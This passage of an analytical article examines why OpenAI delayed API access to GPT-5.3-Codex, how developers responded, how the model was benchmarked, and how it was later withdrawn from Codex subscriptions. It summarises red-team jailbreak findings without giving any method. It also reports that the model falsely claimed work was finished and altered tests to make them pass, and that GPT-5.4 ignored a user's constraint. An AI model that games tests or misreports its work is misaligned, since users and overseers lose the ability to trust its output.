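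OpenAI did not say that the model was waiting for either feature. The API and Codex already shared a basic message format, so the features added to a connection that already worked. GitHub also began offering the model in Copilot, using GitHub's own harness, two weeks before OpenAI released the label. The features may have made the API launch smoother without being essential.

### Safety was a stronger reason in February

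The evidence that safety explains the delay is stronger for GPT-5.3-Codex than for the earlier models. OpenAI released the model knowing how people could get around its safety reasoner.

According to the model's system card, OpenAI had testers spend 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of defeating a safeguard across many requests. They found 6 that worked on all the test requests and 14 that worked on most. In a separate exercise, testers found 132 cases in which the reasoner failed to block something it should have. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, developed its own jailbreak in about ten hours. The jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

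OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks its testers found were not serious enough to stop the launch, partly because it had other safeguards, such as its record of each account's behaviour. With that record, OpenAI would probably catch someone who tried a jailbreak 200 times from one ChatGPT account. The record is less useful when thousands of people share an API key, so the same weakness in the reasoner was more dangerous in the API.

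This is a good reason to have delayed API access, though OpenAI did not state it explicitly. The length of the delay is harder to judge, because OpenAI did not report which safeguards it finished before 24 February.

### Why Copilot got the model early

The Copilot rollout, which began four days after the launch, is the strongest evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted the model only for Codex. If OpenAI had wanted to move people from rival coding tools to ChatGPT subscriptions, it would have had an obvious reason to make GitHub wait like everyone else.

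In February, OpenAI gave GitHub access to GPT-5.3-Codex 15 days before ordinary API customers. GitHub had no such lead with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which GitHub (2025) announced for Copilot on 4 December, the day the model reached the API.

The early rollout fits the safety explanation fairly well. Copilot users sign in with GitHub accounts, and GitHub can suspend people who misuse the service. OpenAI could also arrange safeguards with one large company much faster than with every business that uses its API. But the terms of the arrangement are not public.

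Copilot is also an unusual competitor because its owner, Microsoft, is a major investor in OpenAI. OpenAI may have had financial or contractual reasons to supply it. Business reasons could therefore still explain the delay if OpenAI was willing to share the model with Microsoft but not with smaller companies building their own coding agents. Cursor would be a better test because Microsoft does not own it, but it is not clear whether Cursor received the full model before 24 February.

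### Was OpenAI short of computing capacity?

OpenAI has been fairly open about capacity problems in other cases. It cited capacity when it limited access to Spark in February and when it took newer models away from free users in March. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said a fast version of that model would start with selected customers "as we expand capacity". It would be a little odd for OpenAI to hide the same reason behind a safety statement in February.

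OpenAI's other decisions that month are also evidence against a severe shortage of computing power. It doubled subscribers' usage limits, opened Codex to free users and let GitHub offer the new model in Copilot. The Copilot rollout would have added little to OpenAI's load if Microsoft supplied the chips, but it is unclear who ran the model.

The promotion could have used up the spare capacity the API needed. Even then, OpenAI could have opened the API with low limits and raised them over time. Many API customers would also have switched from GPT-5.2-Codex, freeing some of the chips running the older model. Capacity may have influenced the date, but there is less evidence for it than for the other two explanations.

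### Claude Opus 4.6 and the value of a head start

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex, as Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.3-Codex* noted. This gave OpenAI a commercial reason not to wait until it could release the model everywhere. Holding the model until 24 February would have let OpenAI release it in Codex and the API together, but Codex users would have spent almost three weeks without a new OpenAI model to compare with Anthropic's.

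Both safety and business could therefore explain the timing. Competition may have determined when OpenAI released the model in Codex, while unfinished safeguards may have determined when it released the model in the API. OpenAI has not described its decision this way, and the shared launch date could be a coincidence.

Comparing OpenAI's release with Anthropic's would not show whether safety or business explains the delay. If one company releases a model in its API on launch day and another waits, the second may be waiting to protect its own product, or because its model is riskier or its API safeguards are weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI also assess their models under different safety policies.

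Whatever OpenAI's motive, the delays gave Codex a real advantage because each new model was replaced so quickly. The table below shows how many days each model was OpenAI's newest Codex model, up to the release of GPT-5.4.

| Model | Days as the newest Codex model | Of those, days in the API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 29 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 49 | 22 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 28 | 9 |
| Total | 106 | 45 |

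API customers had the newest Codex model for only about 42% of this period. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the share was about a third, because the 19-day wait covered most of the time in which a coding company could have advertised it as OpenAI's latest model.

### Why later models barely waited

The long delays ended with GPT-5.4. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 with computer vision, tool use enhancements* (2026) reported that it was available in ChatGPT, Codex and the API on 5 March. It was also the first general-purpose model to have OpenAI's High cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes these safeguards as building on the approach developed for GPT-5.3-Codex.

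The timing supports the safety explanation. OpenAI had opened the API to its first High model only nine days before GPT-5.4, so it could reuse much of that work. If OpenAI had simply wanted to reserve its best coding model for Codex, it would have had good reason to delay GPT-5.4 too, which, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, beat GPT-5.3-Codex on all the relevant benchmarks.

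But Willison also wondered whether OpenAI had merged its separate line of Codex models into the main one. That now looks likely, since the API changelog lists no new model with "Codex" in its name between GPT-5.3-Codex and early November. A general-purpose model is useful for far more than coding, so OpenAI would lose more business by holding it back from the API. Such a model would also need less adapting for other companies' software. For these reasons, GPT-5.4 might have launched everywhere at once even if the safeguards had taken no extra time.

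GPT-5.5 is a clearer example of a safety delay. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) said that "API deployments require different safeguards" and that the company was discussing the requirements with customers. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) likewise reported that API access would follow once OpenAI had added more cybersecurity guardrails, and access opened the next day.

OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 system card at the same time to describe the additional safeguards. OpenAI wanted more insight into possible abuse where API customers had a lot of security-related traffic or offered products that help people write code. Some of these customers would let OpenAI keep content that its classifiers had flagged as a severe cybersecurity risk, and others would share information about threats. Agreements like these take time to arrange, and OpenAI may have faced similar work in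 February, when its API safeguards for High models were new.

GPT-5.5 was also better at hacking. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, which neither GPT-5.3-Codex nor GPT-5.4 had managed. Because its API release was delayed by only one day, it is unlikely that OpenAI set the length of each delay by the model's hacking ability alone. The short wait would make sense if most of the safeguards already existed.

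With later models, OpenAI limited access by customer instead of by product. At the US government's request, it first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, who could use it in both Codex and the API, and released it more widely in the API on 9 July. GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, went first to selected organisations in the company's Daybreak programme for cyber defenders. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that ChatGPT customers and API developers would get the model "in the coming days", and SiliconANGLE reported the same for Codex. OpenAI's changelog dates the API release to 3 September, but that may be when the release was announced rather than when general access began.

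OpenAI therefore planned no period of Codex exclusivity for what was then its most capable hacking model. Holding back the whole API had become less necessary because OpenAI could now check organisations' identities before giving them access, and could block a single end user in the API when a customer supplied safety identifiers.

OpenAI also brought Codex and the API closer together commercially. On 10 September, it released a test version of its Agents API, which lets other companies build agents on a Codex harness that OpenAI runs for them. In late October, it began offering eligible ChatGPT Pro and Business subscribers up to $500 a month in API credits. Both changes came at least six months after the delays had shortened, so they do not explain why GPT-5.4 launched everywhere at once.

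## How developers responded to the launch without an API

Early discussion of GPT-5.3-Codex was mostly about how well it worked. In the launch thread on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, only a handful of top-level comments mentioned the API or asked about outside tools. People who already paid for ChatGPT could try the model immediately. The missing API mattered more to people who wanted to automate work, add the model to their own product or test it.

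Forum posts do not show how common a view was, because people are more likely to post when something delights or annoys them. The early posts were also based on very little use of the model. One Hacker News commenter, xXSLAYERXx, wrote on 6 February that they had never been as productive as in a week with Codex, when they merged 26 of 28 sets of code changes. They could have used GPT-5.3-Codex for only the last day or so of that work.

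### Speed and results

In OpenAI's launch thread on its community forum, one user called the model "pretty fantastic" after an hour. They liked that it was fast and wrote a failing test before building a feature. Another forum user, who worked in VS Code, found it less likely to start writing code when they only wanted to talk through an idea. On Hacker News, energy123 found it much faster at the same task, and binsquare said it had solved on the first try a problem that GPT-5.2 could not.

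But Binsquare also thought GPT-5.3-Codex was slower, and a user in OpenAI's thread estimated that it ran at about a third of the speed of GPT-5.2-Codex, but hoped launch-day traffic was the cause. These reports don't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's claim of a 25% improvement, because the time a job takes depends on how long the model thinks, how busy the servers are, and how fast the model produces each token.

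Others in the same thread complained about quality. One agreed that the model was faster but thought it was no smarter than 5.2, and said it often worked around a bug instead of fixing it. Another had asked the model for a small change to a threshold. It replied that it would make the change, then stopped until the user typed "do it". This happened twice in ten minutes. The model was designed to give progress updates as it worked, and Codex may have treated an update as the end of the job.

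*ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected dozens of reactions in mid-February. Christopher Ehrlich used the model to convert the 1989 game SimCity from C to TypeScript, and had it running in a browser within days without reading any of the code. Ehrlich ran both versions on arbitrary inputs and made the agent continue until their results always matched. The check was necessary because, in Ehrlich's experience, the model would still falsely report that work was finished and alter tests to make them pass.

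Developers who compared GPT-5.3-Codex with Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about which was better. Thomas Ahle reported that Claude had been stuck for hours on a problem that GPT-5.3-Codex fixed in ten minutes. A user called deepfates gave both models the same puzzle and preferred Opus, because Codex was too quick to agree and start building. Mowshowitz judged the two products competitive for coding and advised serious users to try both.

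### Missing models and failed sign-ins

Some paying subscribers could not find the model, in many cases probably because their software was out of date. A Plus subscriber in OpenAI's thread had refreshed the page and logged out and back in without success, and another user replied that updating the CLI had worked for them. *OpenAI's GPT-Codex-5.3 is here*, a developer's blog post from launch day, gave the same advice. On Hacker News, haneul said their CLI had not detected a new version, but the model appeared after a manual update.

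One person in OpenAI's thread could not use ChatGPT to sign in to the VS Code extension, even after trying three browsers, reinstalling the extension and restarting the computer. The sign-in worked a day and a half later, but they could not identify anything that had changed.

A Plus subscriber in the same thread got an error message saying that GPT-5.3-Codex "is not supported when using Codex with a ChatGPT account", although a ChatGPT account was then the only official way to use the model in Codex. The subscriber could not tell from the message whether the fault lay in the software, the account or OpenAI's servers. A free user who had typed the model's name into a settings file saw the same message and called it false. In that case, the actual obstacle was the user's plan.

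Users also gave each other conflicting advice. Later in OpenAI's thread, one reply told a Plus subscriber to use the CLI or the desktop app. Another said that anyone who had not already used the model had to verify their identity first. That was probably wrong as a general rule, since OpenAI tied its identity checks to cybersecurity activity, but a subscriber without the model had no easy way to tell. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a user was still stuck on GPT-5.2-Codex after three days of trying. Silent rerouting to GPT-5.2 also confused people who thought they had the new model.

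### Customers with API keys

On Hacker News, jiggawatts, who had a prepaid OpenAI account, complained that they could not use GPT-5.3-Codex with their API key, even in the Codex CLI. The model was also missing from Microsoft Foundry, which already had Anthropic's new release. Jiggawatts accused OpenAI of failing at basics like "make our own models available to our own coding agents". When zozbot234 replied that the model was not in the API yet, jiggawatts took this as confirmation that OpenAI was struggling to supply its own channels.

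The complaint assumed that OpenAI had tried and failed to release the model everywhere, although OpenAI's launch post presented the delay as a safety measure. But jiggawatts was right that a customer could have credit with OpenAI, run OpenAI's own program and still not get its newest coding model.

In *When is gpt-5.3-codex available in the API*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the first user asked why there was a wait if the model was finished. Another suggested cybersecurity risk as the reason and quoted the system card. A third concluded that OpenAI would not release the model before "nerfing it" (making it weaker). Someone else asked how API use differed from other use and was told that API customers could send many requests at once and so search for software flaws on a large scale.

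That guess matched the risk Goldman had described on launch day. But OpenAI had not explained the difference, so customers had to infer a reason from the system card.

One participant wrote that the wait felt like "an age" by AI standards and asked for a timeline. Another then asked OpenAI's team and reported that the release should happen "very soon", but gave no date. That left companies with little basis for deciding whether to wait or switch to another model.

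### Outside tools connected through ChatGPT

At least one outside coding tool had GPT-5.3-Codex on the first day. Roo Code (2026) announced on 5 February that people could use the model in its agent with a ChatGPT Plus or Pro subscription and "no separate API billing". This was possible because Roo Code had added ChatGPT sign-in on 15 January. In practice, then, the model was available beyond the four Codex surfaces that OpenAI listed.

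OpenCode, another coding agent, took longer to support the model. On Hacker News, edem asked whether the model would work in OpenCode, and tfehring replied that OpenCode accepted ChatGPT sign-in but did not offer the new model yet. mrbeandev (2026) proposed an update to an OpenCode plug-in that handles this sign-in. By 10 February, a user was asking the plug-in's maintainer to approve the update. Meanwhile, others ran mrbeandev's own copy, and at least one got an error message that the model was not supported. A subscriber's access to the model in OpenCode could therefore depend on when a volunteer updated a plug-in.

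Edem was asking partly because Anthropic had begun blocking people from using their Claude subscriptions in OpenCode. Another commenter, InsideOutSanta, wrote that OpenAI had said it would allow this with ChatGPT subscriptions. Anthropic sold Opus 4.6 through its API from the first day but tried to limit its subscriptions to its own products, whereas OpenAI apparently let subscribers use GPT-5.3-Codex in other products but kept it out of the API.

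An API was much more flexible for toolmakers. Roo Code added Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in the same release. Its users could reach Opus 4.6 through six services, including Anthropic, Amazon and Google, and choose how to pay, but they needed a ChatGPT subscription to use GPT-5.3-Codex.

On 9 February, Altman announced that the model was "rolling out today in Cursor, Github, and VS Code", in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Cursor's forum announcement had left the timing unclear, but the post indicates that Cursor got the model on the same day as Copilot, two weeks before the API opened. This weakens the idea that OpenAI was trying to keep the model from competitors, since Microsoft's stake in OpenAI cannot explain Cursor's early access. The remaining complaint was that OpenAI chose which competitors got the model early.

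### What independent testers could measure

Mowshowitz noted that without an API there was no "usual array of benchmarks", so "We have to mostly accept OpenAI's choices on what to show us." Independent testers normally write a program that sends each task to a model's API, runs the commands the model issues, checks the result and counts the tokens. They then multiply the token count by the price to calculate the cost. Until 24 February, most of them had neither API access to GPT-5.3-Codex nor a price for its tokens.

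The price matters because token counts alone can mislead. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* gives these figures for running the index, a set of ten tests by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis:

| Model | Output tokens | Cost of the full index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 58 million | $2,486 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 130 million | $2,304 |

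GPT-5.2 wrote more than twice as much text as Claude and still cost less, so Altman's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex used less than half the tokens of its predecessor was not enough to compare its cost with Claude's. On Hacker News, arjun810 reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was easily the best model on their company's web application and "much faster and cheaper", but added that the cost was not relevant yet because people could use the model only through a ChatGPT plan.

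Even OpenAI's own results were hard to compare with Anthropic's. Another commenter in that thread, modeless, could find only one test that both companies had reported in the same form, Terminal-Bench 2.0. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on it and Opus 4.6 scored 65.4%. Mowshowitz also compared their OSWorld results, where Opus scored 72.7% to GPT-5.3-Codex's 64.7%, but modeless did not think the two companies had used the same version of the test.

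### Testing the model inside Codex

A tester with a ChatGPT subscription could have run GPT-5.3-Codex in the Codex CLI, but the score would have measured the model and the harness together. Codex automatically compacts long sessions, which might let the model finish a task that would run out of context in a simpler program. Its sandbox also blocks network access, which might make the model fail a task that needs a download. A company couldn't tell from either result how the model would perform in its own software.

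GPT-5.5's Terminal-Bench scores in two harnesses differed by five points. A similar gap could explain part of GPT-5.3-Codex's 12-point lead over Opus 4.6, but not all of it.

Testers using a ChatGPT account would also have faced usage limits and the risk of rerouting. If a benchmark included hacking tasks, OpenAI's monitor might have sent some of them to GPT-5.2, and the testers would have recorded the older model's answers as GPT-5.3-Codex's.

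### METR, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, published a result on 20 February, four days before the API opened. METR measures a model's "time horizon". It estimates how long a human expert would take on each of more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve to the model's results, and reports the task length at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. A six-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take an expert six hours, not to how long the model works.

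According to *AGI Progress Journal* (2026), METR's first figures were:

| Model | 50% time horizon, as published on 20 February |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.6 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 hours |

The difference of about 1% suggests that GPT-5.3-Codex made little or no progress on this test. It is too small to support *AGI Progress Journal*'s description of the result as a regression. The much longer horizon for Opus 4.6 is also uncertain. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that it had too few tasks hard enough to separate the strongest models. All three figures are out of date because METR corrected a calculation error on 3 March.

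METR seems to have had special access. The news site Aigazine reported that OpenAI had given METR access to the model through the API. That is plausible because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes running each task six times, about 1,000 runs in total, which would be awkward on a subscription. METR chooses a harness, which can be Codex, Claude Code or a more general one, by testing the model on a small group of tasks, but it does not identify the harness it used for GPT-5.3-Codex.

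The lack of a public API does not appear to have slowed METR's evaluation of GPT-5.3-Codex. The evaluation took 15 days, and METR says one takes at least one to two weeks. METR published its result for Opus 4.6 on the same day as its GPT-5.3-Codex result, even though Anthropic had released that model with API access.

Artificial Analysis ranked Opus 4.6 before it ranked GPT-5.3-Codex. In early February, Opus 4.6 was already first on its index, while The Decoder was still waiting for the GPT-5.3-Codex result and expected that model to pull ahead in coding. Artificial Analysis eventually gave GPT-5.3-Codex 54 points and Opus 4.6 53. It is unclear whether Artificial Analysis had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex or had to wait for the API.

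Vals AI, another benchmarking company, probably waited for the API, since it lists the model's release date as 24 February and gives OpenAI's API price. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 62.36% accuracy across Vals AI's tests. It ranked second of 45 models on problems from an international programming olympiad, third of 95 on LiveCodeBench and fifth of 55 on SWE-bench, an older benchmark related to SWE-Bench Pro. These results support OpenAI's description of the model as strong at coding, but not its launch-day claim that it was the most capable coding model.

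### Depending on a competitor

The missing API was a bigger problem for companies that sold coding tools than for the people who used them. These companies buy their most important component, the model, from OpenAI and compete with OpenAI for the same developers. In February, OpenAI's own product and the competitors OpenAI had chosen to supply had a better model than these companies could buy, and the companies did not know how long this would last. They could improve their own harnesses, but that could not make up for lacking the better model.

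On Hacker News, DrBazza asked whether coding agents were still in a "walled-garden phase", with no common standard to connect them. Another commenter, Satvikpendem, was considering a service that offers models from many companies, because using Codex or Claude Code would mean depending on one provider.

While they waited for the API, customers knew only that it would come "soon." The wait lasted 19 days, which may seem short in hindsight, but GPT-5.4 replaced the model nine days after the API opened.

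Another reply was that subscriptions were cheap. When Tiberium explained on Hacker News that the model had no API price yet, nine_k joked that it was "ready, but not yet", and yunyu asked whether people couldn't just use it outside the API. This was a good answer for individuals. Aerhardt reported coding for six to nine hours a day on the $20 plan without reaching a limit, although mostly with earlier models. Jan Slominski, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought Plus allowed about as much use as Anthropic's $100 plan.

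The cheap plan was of little use to a company with its own product unless, like Roo Code, the company relied on its customers' ChatGPT accounts. The low price also made competing harder, because a company that paid for every token had to match a subscription that let some people work all day for $20 a month.

### Once the API opened

After the API release, developers stopped arguing about its timing and began discussing how it worked. In *When is gpt-5.3-codex available in the API*, a user responded to the post announcing the release by complaining about the new label that separates progress updates from final answers. Developers had to store this label and send it back with every earlier message from the model, because leaving it out could make the model perform worse. The user objected to having to add support for it throughout their software while OpenAI still had not restored an older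 feature for naming the participants in a conversation.

Microsoft added the model to Foundry on the same day, as Moneypenny (2026) announced in *New Azure Open AI models bring fast, expressive, and real‑time AI experiences*. This dealt with jiggawatts' other complaint, but some customers still had to apply for access. On 14 March, Cao (2026), whose company was by then waiting for two models, wrote on Microsoft's question-and-answer site that Microsoft had not replied to two applications. Cao's company was building an agent platform for developers, so it was the kind of customer that had been waiting for the API.

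On 18 March, GitHub (2026) made GPT-5.3-Codex its first model with long-term support, and committed to keeping it available to Copilot Business and Enterprise customers until 4 February 2027. OpenAI had made no such promise for Codex or the API. GitHub said these customers needed stability for their internal security and safety reviews. It also reported that an unusually high share of the model's code survived in their projects, but did not publish the figure. GitHub's commitment became more valuable when OpenAI later removed the model from ChatGPT subscriptions, which angered some subscribers.

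## How the model left Codex subscriptions and stayed in the API

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-5.3-Codex and the general-purpose GPT-5.2 from Codex for people who sign in with ChatGPT. Both models stayed in the API, so anyone with an API key, including subscribers, could still use them in Codex. This reversed the situation in February, when GPT-5.3-Codex was available in Codex with ChatGPT sign-in but not with an API key.

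### Six days' notice

OpenAI's documentation gave no indication of the removal in the days before the announcement. On 25 May, *Codex Pricing* listed GPT-5.3-Codex among the "latest models" that came with a Plus subscription. A day later, *Codex Models* still listed it under "Recommended models", though it advised starting with GPT-5.5 for most tasks.

OpenAI announced the removal of GPT-5.3-Codex from Codex subscriptions on 27 May, according to one user in a thread on its community forum. Others in the thread said the company's reason was "fleet simplification", which presumably meant offering fewer models. Subscribers could still choose GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 or the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. On its models page, OpenAI described GPT-5.4 as combining the coding capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex with stronger reasoning, which made it the obvious replacement.

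Many subscribers found out only when the model disappeared from their menus. One asked OpenAI to send such news by email because they did not use social media. OpenAI's support staff told another that the disappearance was a technical error.

A participant called VeitB said in the thread that the removal was deliberate. VeitB agreed that it "could have been communicated better" and that users should have had more notice. VeitB also asked OpenAI's team to look at the subscription pages, which users said still listed the model. It is not clear whether VeitB was speaking for OpenAI.

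The outdated pages also started a rumour that OpenAI had kept the model for people on the more expensive Pro plan. One user pointed to a screenshot that seemed to show it on that plan. Another found only GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller, faster model that OpenAI reserved for Pro, which may explain the confusion. But a subscriber paying $200 a month for Pro also complained of losing GPT-5.3-Codex.

In November, Codex still used GPT-5.3-Codex for code review, the feature that checks proposed changes on GitHub, according to OpenAI's rate card for business customers. OpenAI had removed the option to choose the model for other work.

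### How much faster the newer models used up a plan

The most common complaint was that the remaining models used up a subscription's allowance too quickly. OpenAI's own figures from the week before the removal support this. The table shows the limits for Plus and the average number of credits per message. Subscribers bought extra usage in credits.

| Model | Messages per five hours on Plus | Credits per message |
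|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 30–150 | About 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20–100 | About 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15–80 | About 14 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60–350 | About 2 |

A Plus subscriber who moved from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4 could send a third fewer messages, and one who moved to GPT-5.5 could send about half as many. Once the allowance ran out, a message to GPT-5.5 cost nearly three times as much as one to GPT-5.3-Codex.

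OpenAI argued that GPT-5.5 needed far fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 for comparable results. At the token rates OpenAI was then charging Business customers, a long bug fix like the one priced earlier, with about 2 million tokens of mostly cached input, would cost about 24 credits with GPT-5.3-Codex, 31 with GPT-5.4 and 63 with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 would have to use about 62% fewer tokens to match GPT-5.3-Codex's cost.

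Individual reports varied widely. One Plus subscriber estimated that their usable time per session had fallen from about 60 minutes to 20. Another said a simple code analysis had used three or four times as many tokens as before, and expected the weekly allowance to last two or three days. A third reported that changing a logo with GPT-5.4 in 16 files, 36 lines in all, used 11% of a five-hour limit.

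Not everyone had this problem. The user who remembered the 27 May announcement had spent the following days trying GPT-5.4-mini on the kind of work they used to give GPT-5.3-Codex, and had not reached a limit since. One user replied that people who were running out quickly might have too many plug-ins or overlong instruction files, which add tokens to every request. None of these users published a controlled comparison, and project size or the reasoning setting could explain much of the difference in how quickly they reached their limits.

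In June, subscribers had to choose between a model more expensive than GPT-5.3-Codex and a much smaller one. By November, Codex offered GPT-6 Sol. If it used the same number of tokens, the bug fix above would cost 24 credits with GPT-6 Sol, almost exactly what it had cost with GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Complaints about following instructions

Some developers preferred GPT-5.3-Codex for reasons other than cost. One developer who wrote detailed specifications said the model followed them exactly, whereas GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 added features and took shortcuts. The developer asked OpenAI for a model that would follow instructions more closely, even one without the Codex name.

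Another developer, working on a cloud-computing setup, said they had told GPT-5.4 not to put account identifiers directly into the code, but it did so anyway. When they objected, the model replied that it would comply with "your interpretation of the constraint".

OpenAI's own benchmark results are mixed on which model was the better coder. GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.3-Codex on SWE-Bench Pro (57.7% to 56.8%) but lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (75.1% to 77.3%). Such tests also mostly check whether the finished work passes, so a model may not lose points for adding an unwanted feature or ignoring a style rule. Some of the trouble may also have come from habit, since people had spent months learning how to instruct the older model. One critic of the removal doubted that the newer models were worse but was annoyed at having to write prompts differently.

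### Paying for the model by the token

To keep using GPT-5.3-Codex, a subscriber had to log out of the CLI or editor extension and log back in with an API key. At least one user reported that this worked.

One developer who tried it spent almost $8 in an hour and decided it was "not viable". At that rate, the $20 monthly price of Plus would buy two and a half hours. The $8 figure is plausible because the bug fix in the example above costs about 95 cents through the API, and a busy developer might run eight such fixes in an hour.

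Two larger figures from the thread are less informative about GPT-5.3-Codex. One person spent $10 and then $11 in sessions of about two hours, both times with GPT-5.5. Another reported wasting $75 on fixes that left many bugs, but did not make clear which model they had used.

Other developers turned to products that bought access to the model from OpenAI, and found it still available in Cursor and GitHub Copilot. One already had a large Cursor plan, so they used GPT-5.3-Codex there and GPT-5.5 in Codex on the same project, without reaching either product's limits.

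In October, OpenAI began offering some Pro and Business subscribers API credits, which made this route cheaper for them. At $8 an hour, the maximum of $500 a month would pay for about 62 hours with GPT-5.3-Codex. The credits didn't help Plus subscribers, who had made many of the complaints in June.

### Was it really about simplification?

Several users rejected OpenAI's stated reason because the company was still running GPT-5.3-Codex for API customers. One called the removal a "pricing rug pull" that put a proven model behind a higher paywall. Another said moving people from an efficient model to GPT-5.5 could increase the computing OpenAI needed.

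Others in the thread defended the decision, arguing that computing capacity is limited and OpenAI had to retire some models to make room for new ones. One thought the company was probably also reducing the subsidy in its subscriptions, and saw nothing wrong with that.

OpenAI could have saved something without switching the model off. A model needs fewer chips when fewer people use it, and a shorter menu leaves fewer combinations of model and harness to test and support. But OpenAI still had to keep GPT-5.3-Codex working for the API and for code review, so it would have saved less than by retiring the model completely.

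The financial explanation is plausible too. Heavy users of a flat-fee subscription can cost OpenAI more than they pay, but this is much less likely when OpenAI bills for every token. Moving the remaining demand for GPT-5.3-Codex to the API would therefore make it easier to serve at a profit. No public figures show what OpenAI earned or lost on the model, so this is an inference.

Safety does not explain the removal. OpenAI had treated the API in February as needing more work before it could offer the model there safely. Yet in June it kept the model in the API and removed it from Codex subscriptions, where it knew more about its users.

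Many users in the thread threatened to cancel, including a company with a Business plan and someone who worked with a school district. The number who actually cancelled is unknown. Codex's user counts kept rising afterward, but they included ChatGPT Work, so they cannot show whether developers left.

### GitHub kept the model

GitHub, meanwhile, was expanding its use of the model. In March, it had promised Copilot Business and Enterprise customers long-term support for GPT-5.3-Codex until 4 February 2027. On 17 May, two weeks before OpenAI removed the model from its subscriptions, GitHub announced in *GPT-5.3-Codex is now the base model for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) that the model had replaced GPT-4.1 as the default for those customers.

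GitHub's *Base and long-term support (LTS) models* explains that Copilot uses the base model when an organisation has not enabled any other. GitHub enables the base model automatically within 60 days of naming it. Without this default, a bank whose security team takes months to review each new model would have nothing approved for its programmers to use.

GitHub's long-term commitment covered the availability of GPT-5.3-Codex, but not its price. It also excluded individual plans, where GitHub could withdraw the model on its normal schedule. Each request to GPT-5.3-Codex used one of a Copilot plan's "premium requests", whereas GPT-4.1 had used none. GitHub planned to retire GPT-4.1 on 1 June, when it moved Copilot to usage-based billing.

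On 5 June, three days after OpenAI removed GPT-5.3-Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, GitHub retired GPT-5.2-Codex from most of Copilot. GitHub's *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026) suggested GPT-5.3-Codex as the replacement.

One person in the forum thread wondered whether OpenAI's agreement with GitHub had caused the removal. GitHub described the commitment as a partnership with OpenAI, so OpenAI presumably knew it would have to supply the model until February 2027. That helps explain why the model stayed available outside ChatGPT subscriptions, but not why OpenAI removed it from them.

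### GPT-5.4 followed, with a month's notice

OpenAI soon did the same with GPT-5.4. On 31 July, *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian-language edition of its release notes, announced that OpenAI would remove GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini from Codex on 31 August for users signed in with ChatGPT. Both would remain in the API and in Codex sessions that used an API key. OpenAI's November rate card confirms that the removal went ahead.

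OpenAI handled this removal better. It gave subscribers 31 days' notice instead of six, and named GPT-5.6 Terra as the replacement for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-5.4-mini. It also listed places where an old model name might cause trouble, such as saved settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks, so subscribers could update them before the models stopped working.

GPT-5.5 may have been the next model to leave Codex. Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, gave 14 October as the model's departure date. OpenAI's November rate card fits this, since it has no Codex rate for the standard GPT-5.5. Neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.5 was on OpenAI's list of upcoming API retirements in mid-November.

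If Morph's date is right, subscribers had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 for just under six months each. They had GPT-5.3-Codex for less than four.

### How long each route lasted

GPT-5.3-Codex is still in the API in December 2026, but OpenAI announced on 1 October that it would shut the model down on 1 April 2027. It recommended GPT-6 Sol instead.

| Route to GPT-5.3-Codex | First day | Last day | Length | Notice of the end date |
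|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with ChatGPT sign-in | 5 February 2026 | 2 June 2026 | 117 days | 6 days |
| Copilot Business and Enterprise | 9 February 2026 | 4 February 2027 or later | At least 360 days | Over 10 months |
| API | 24 February 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 401 days | 6 months |

Subscribers got the model 19 days before API customers and lost it about ten months sooner. That may be a good trade for someone who wants to try each new model as it appears. The subscription also costs much less for heavy use, judging by the $8 hour. But OpenAI decides which models subscribers can use, and a developer who has built a routine around one may have to change that routine within days.

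A company that sells its own coding tool has more to lose from a sudden removal. It may have spent weeks adjusting prompts and checking results for one model, and its customers expect the tool to keep working. OpenAI's API policy sets a minimum notice period of six months for generally available models and three months for specialised versions such as GPT-5.3-Codex. When OpenAI schedules a model's retirement, it emails the customers using that model, and some may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown date.

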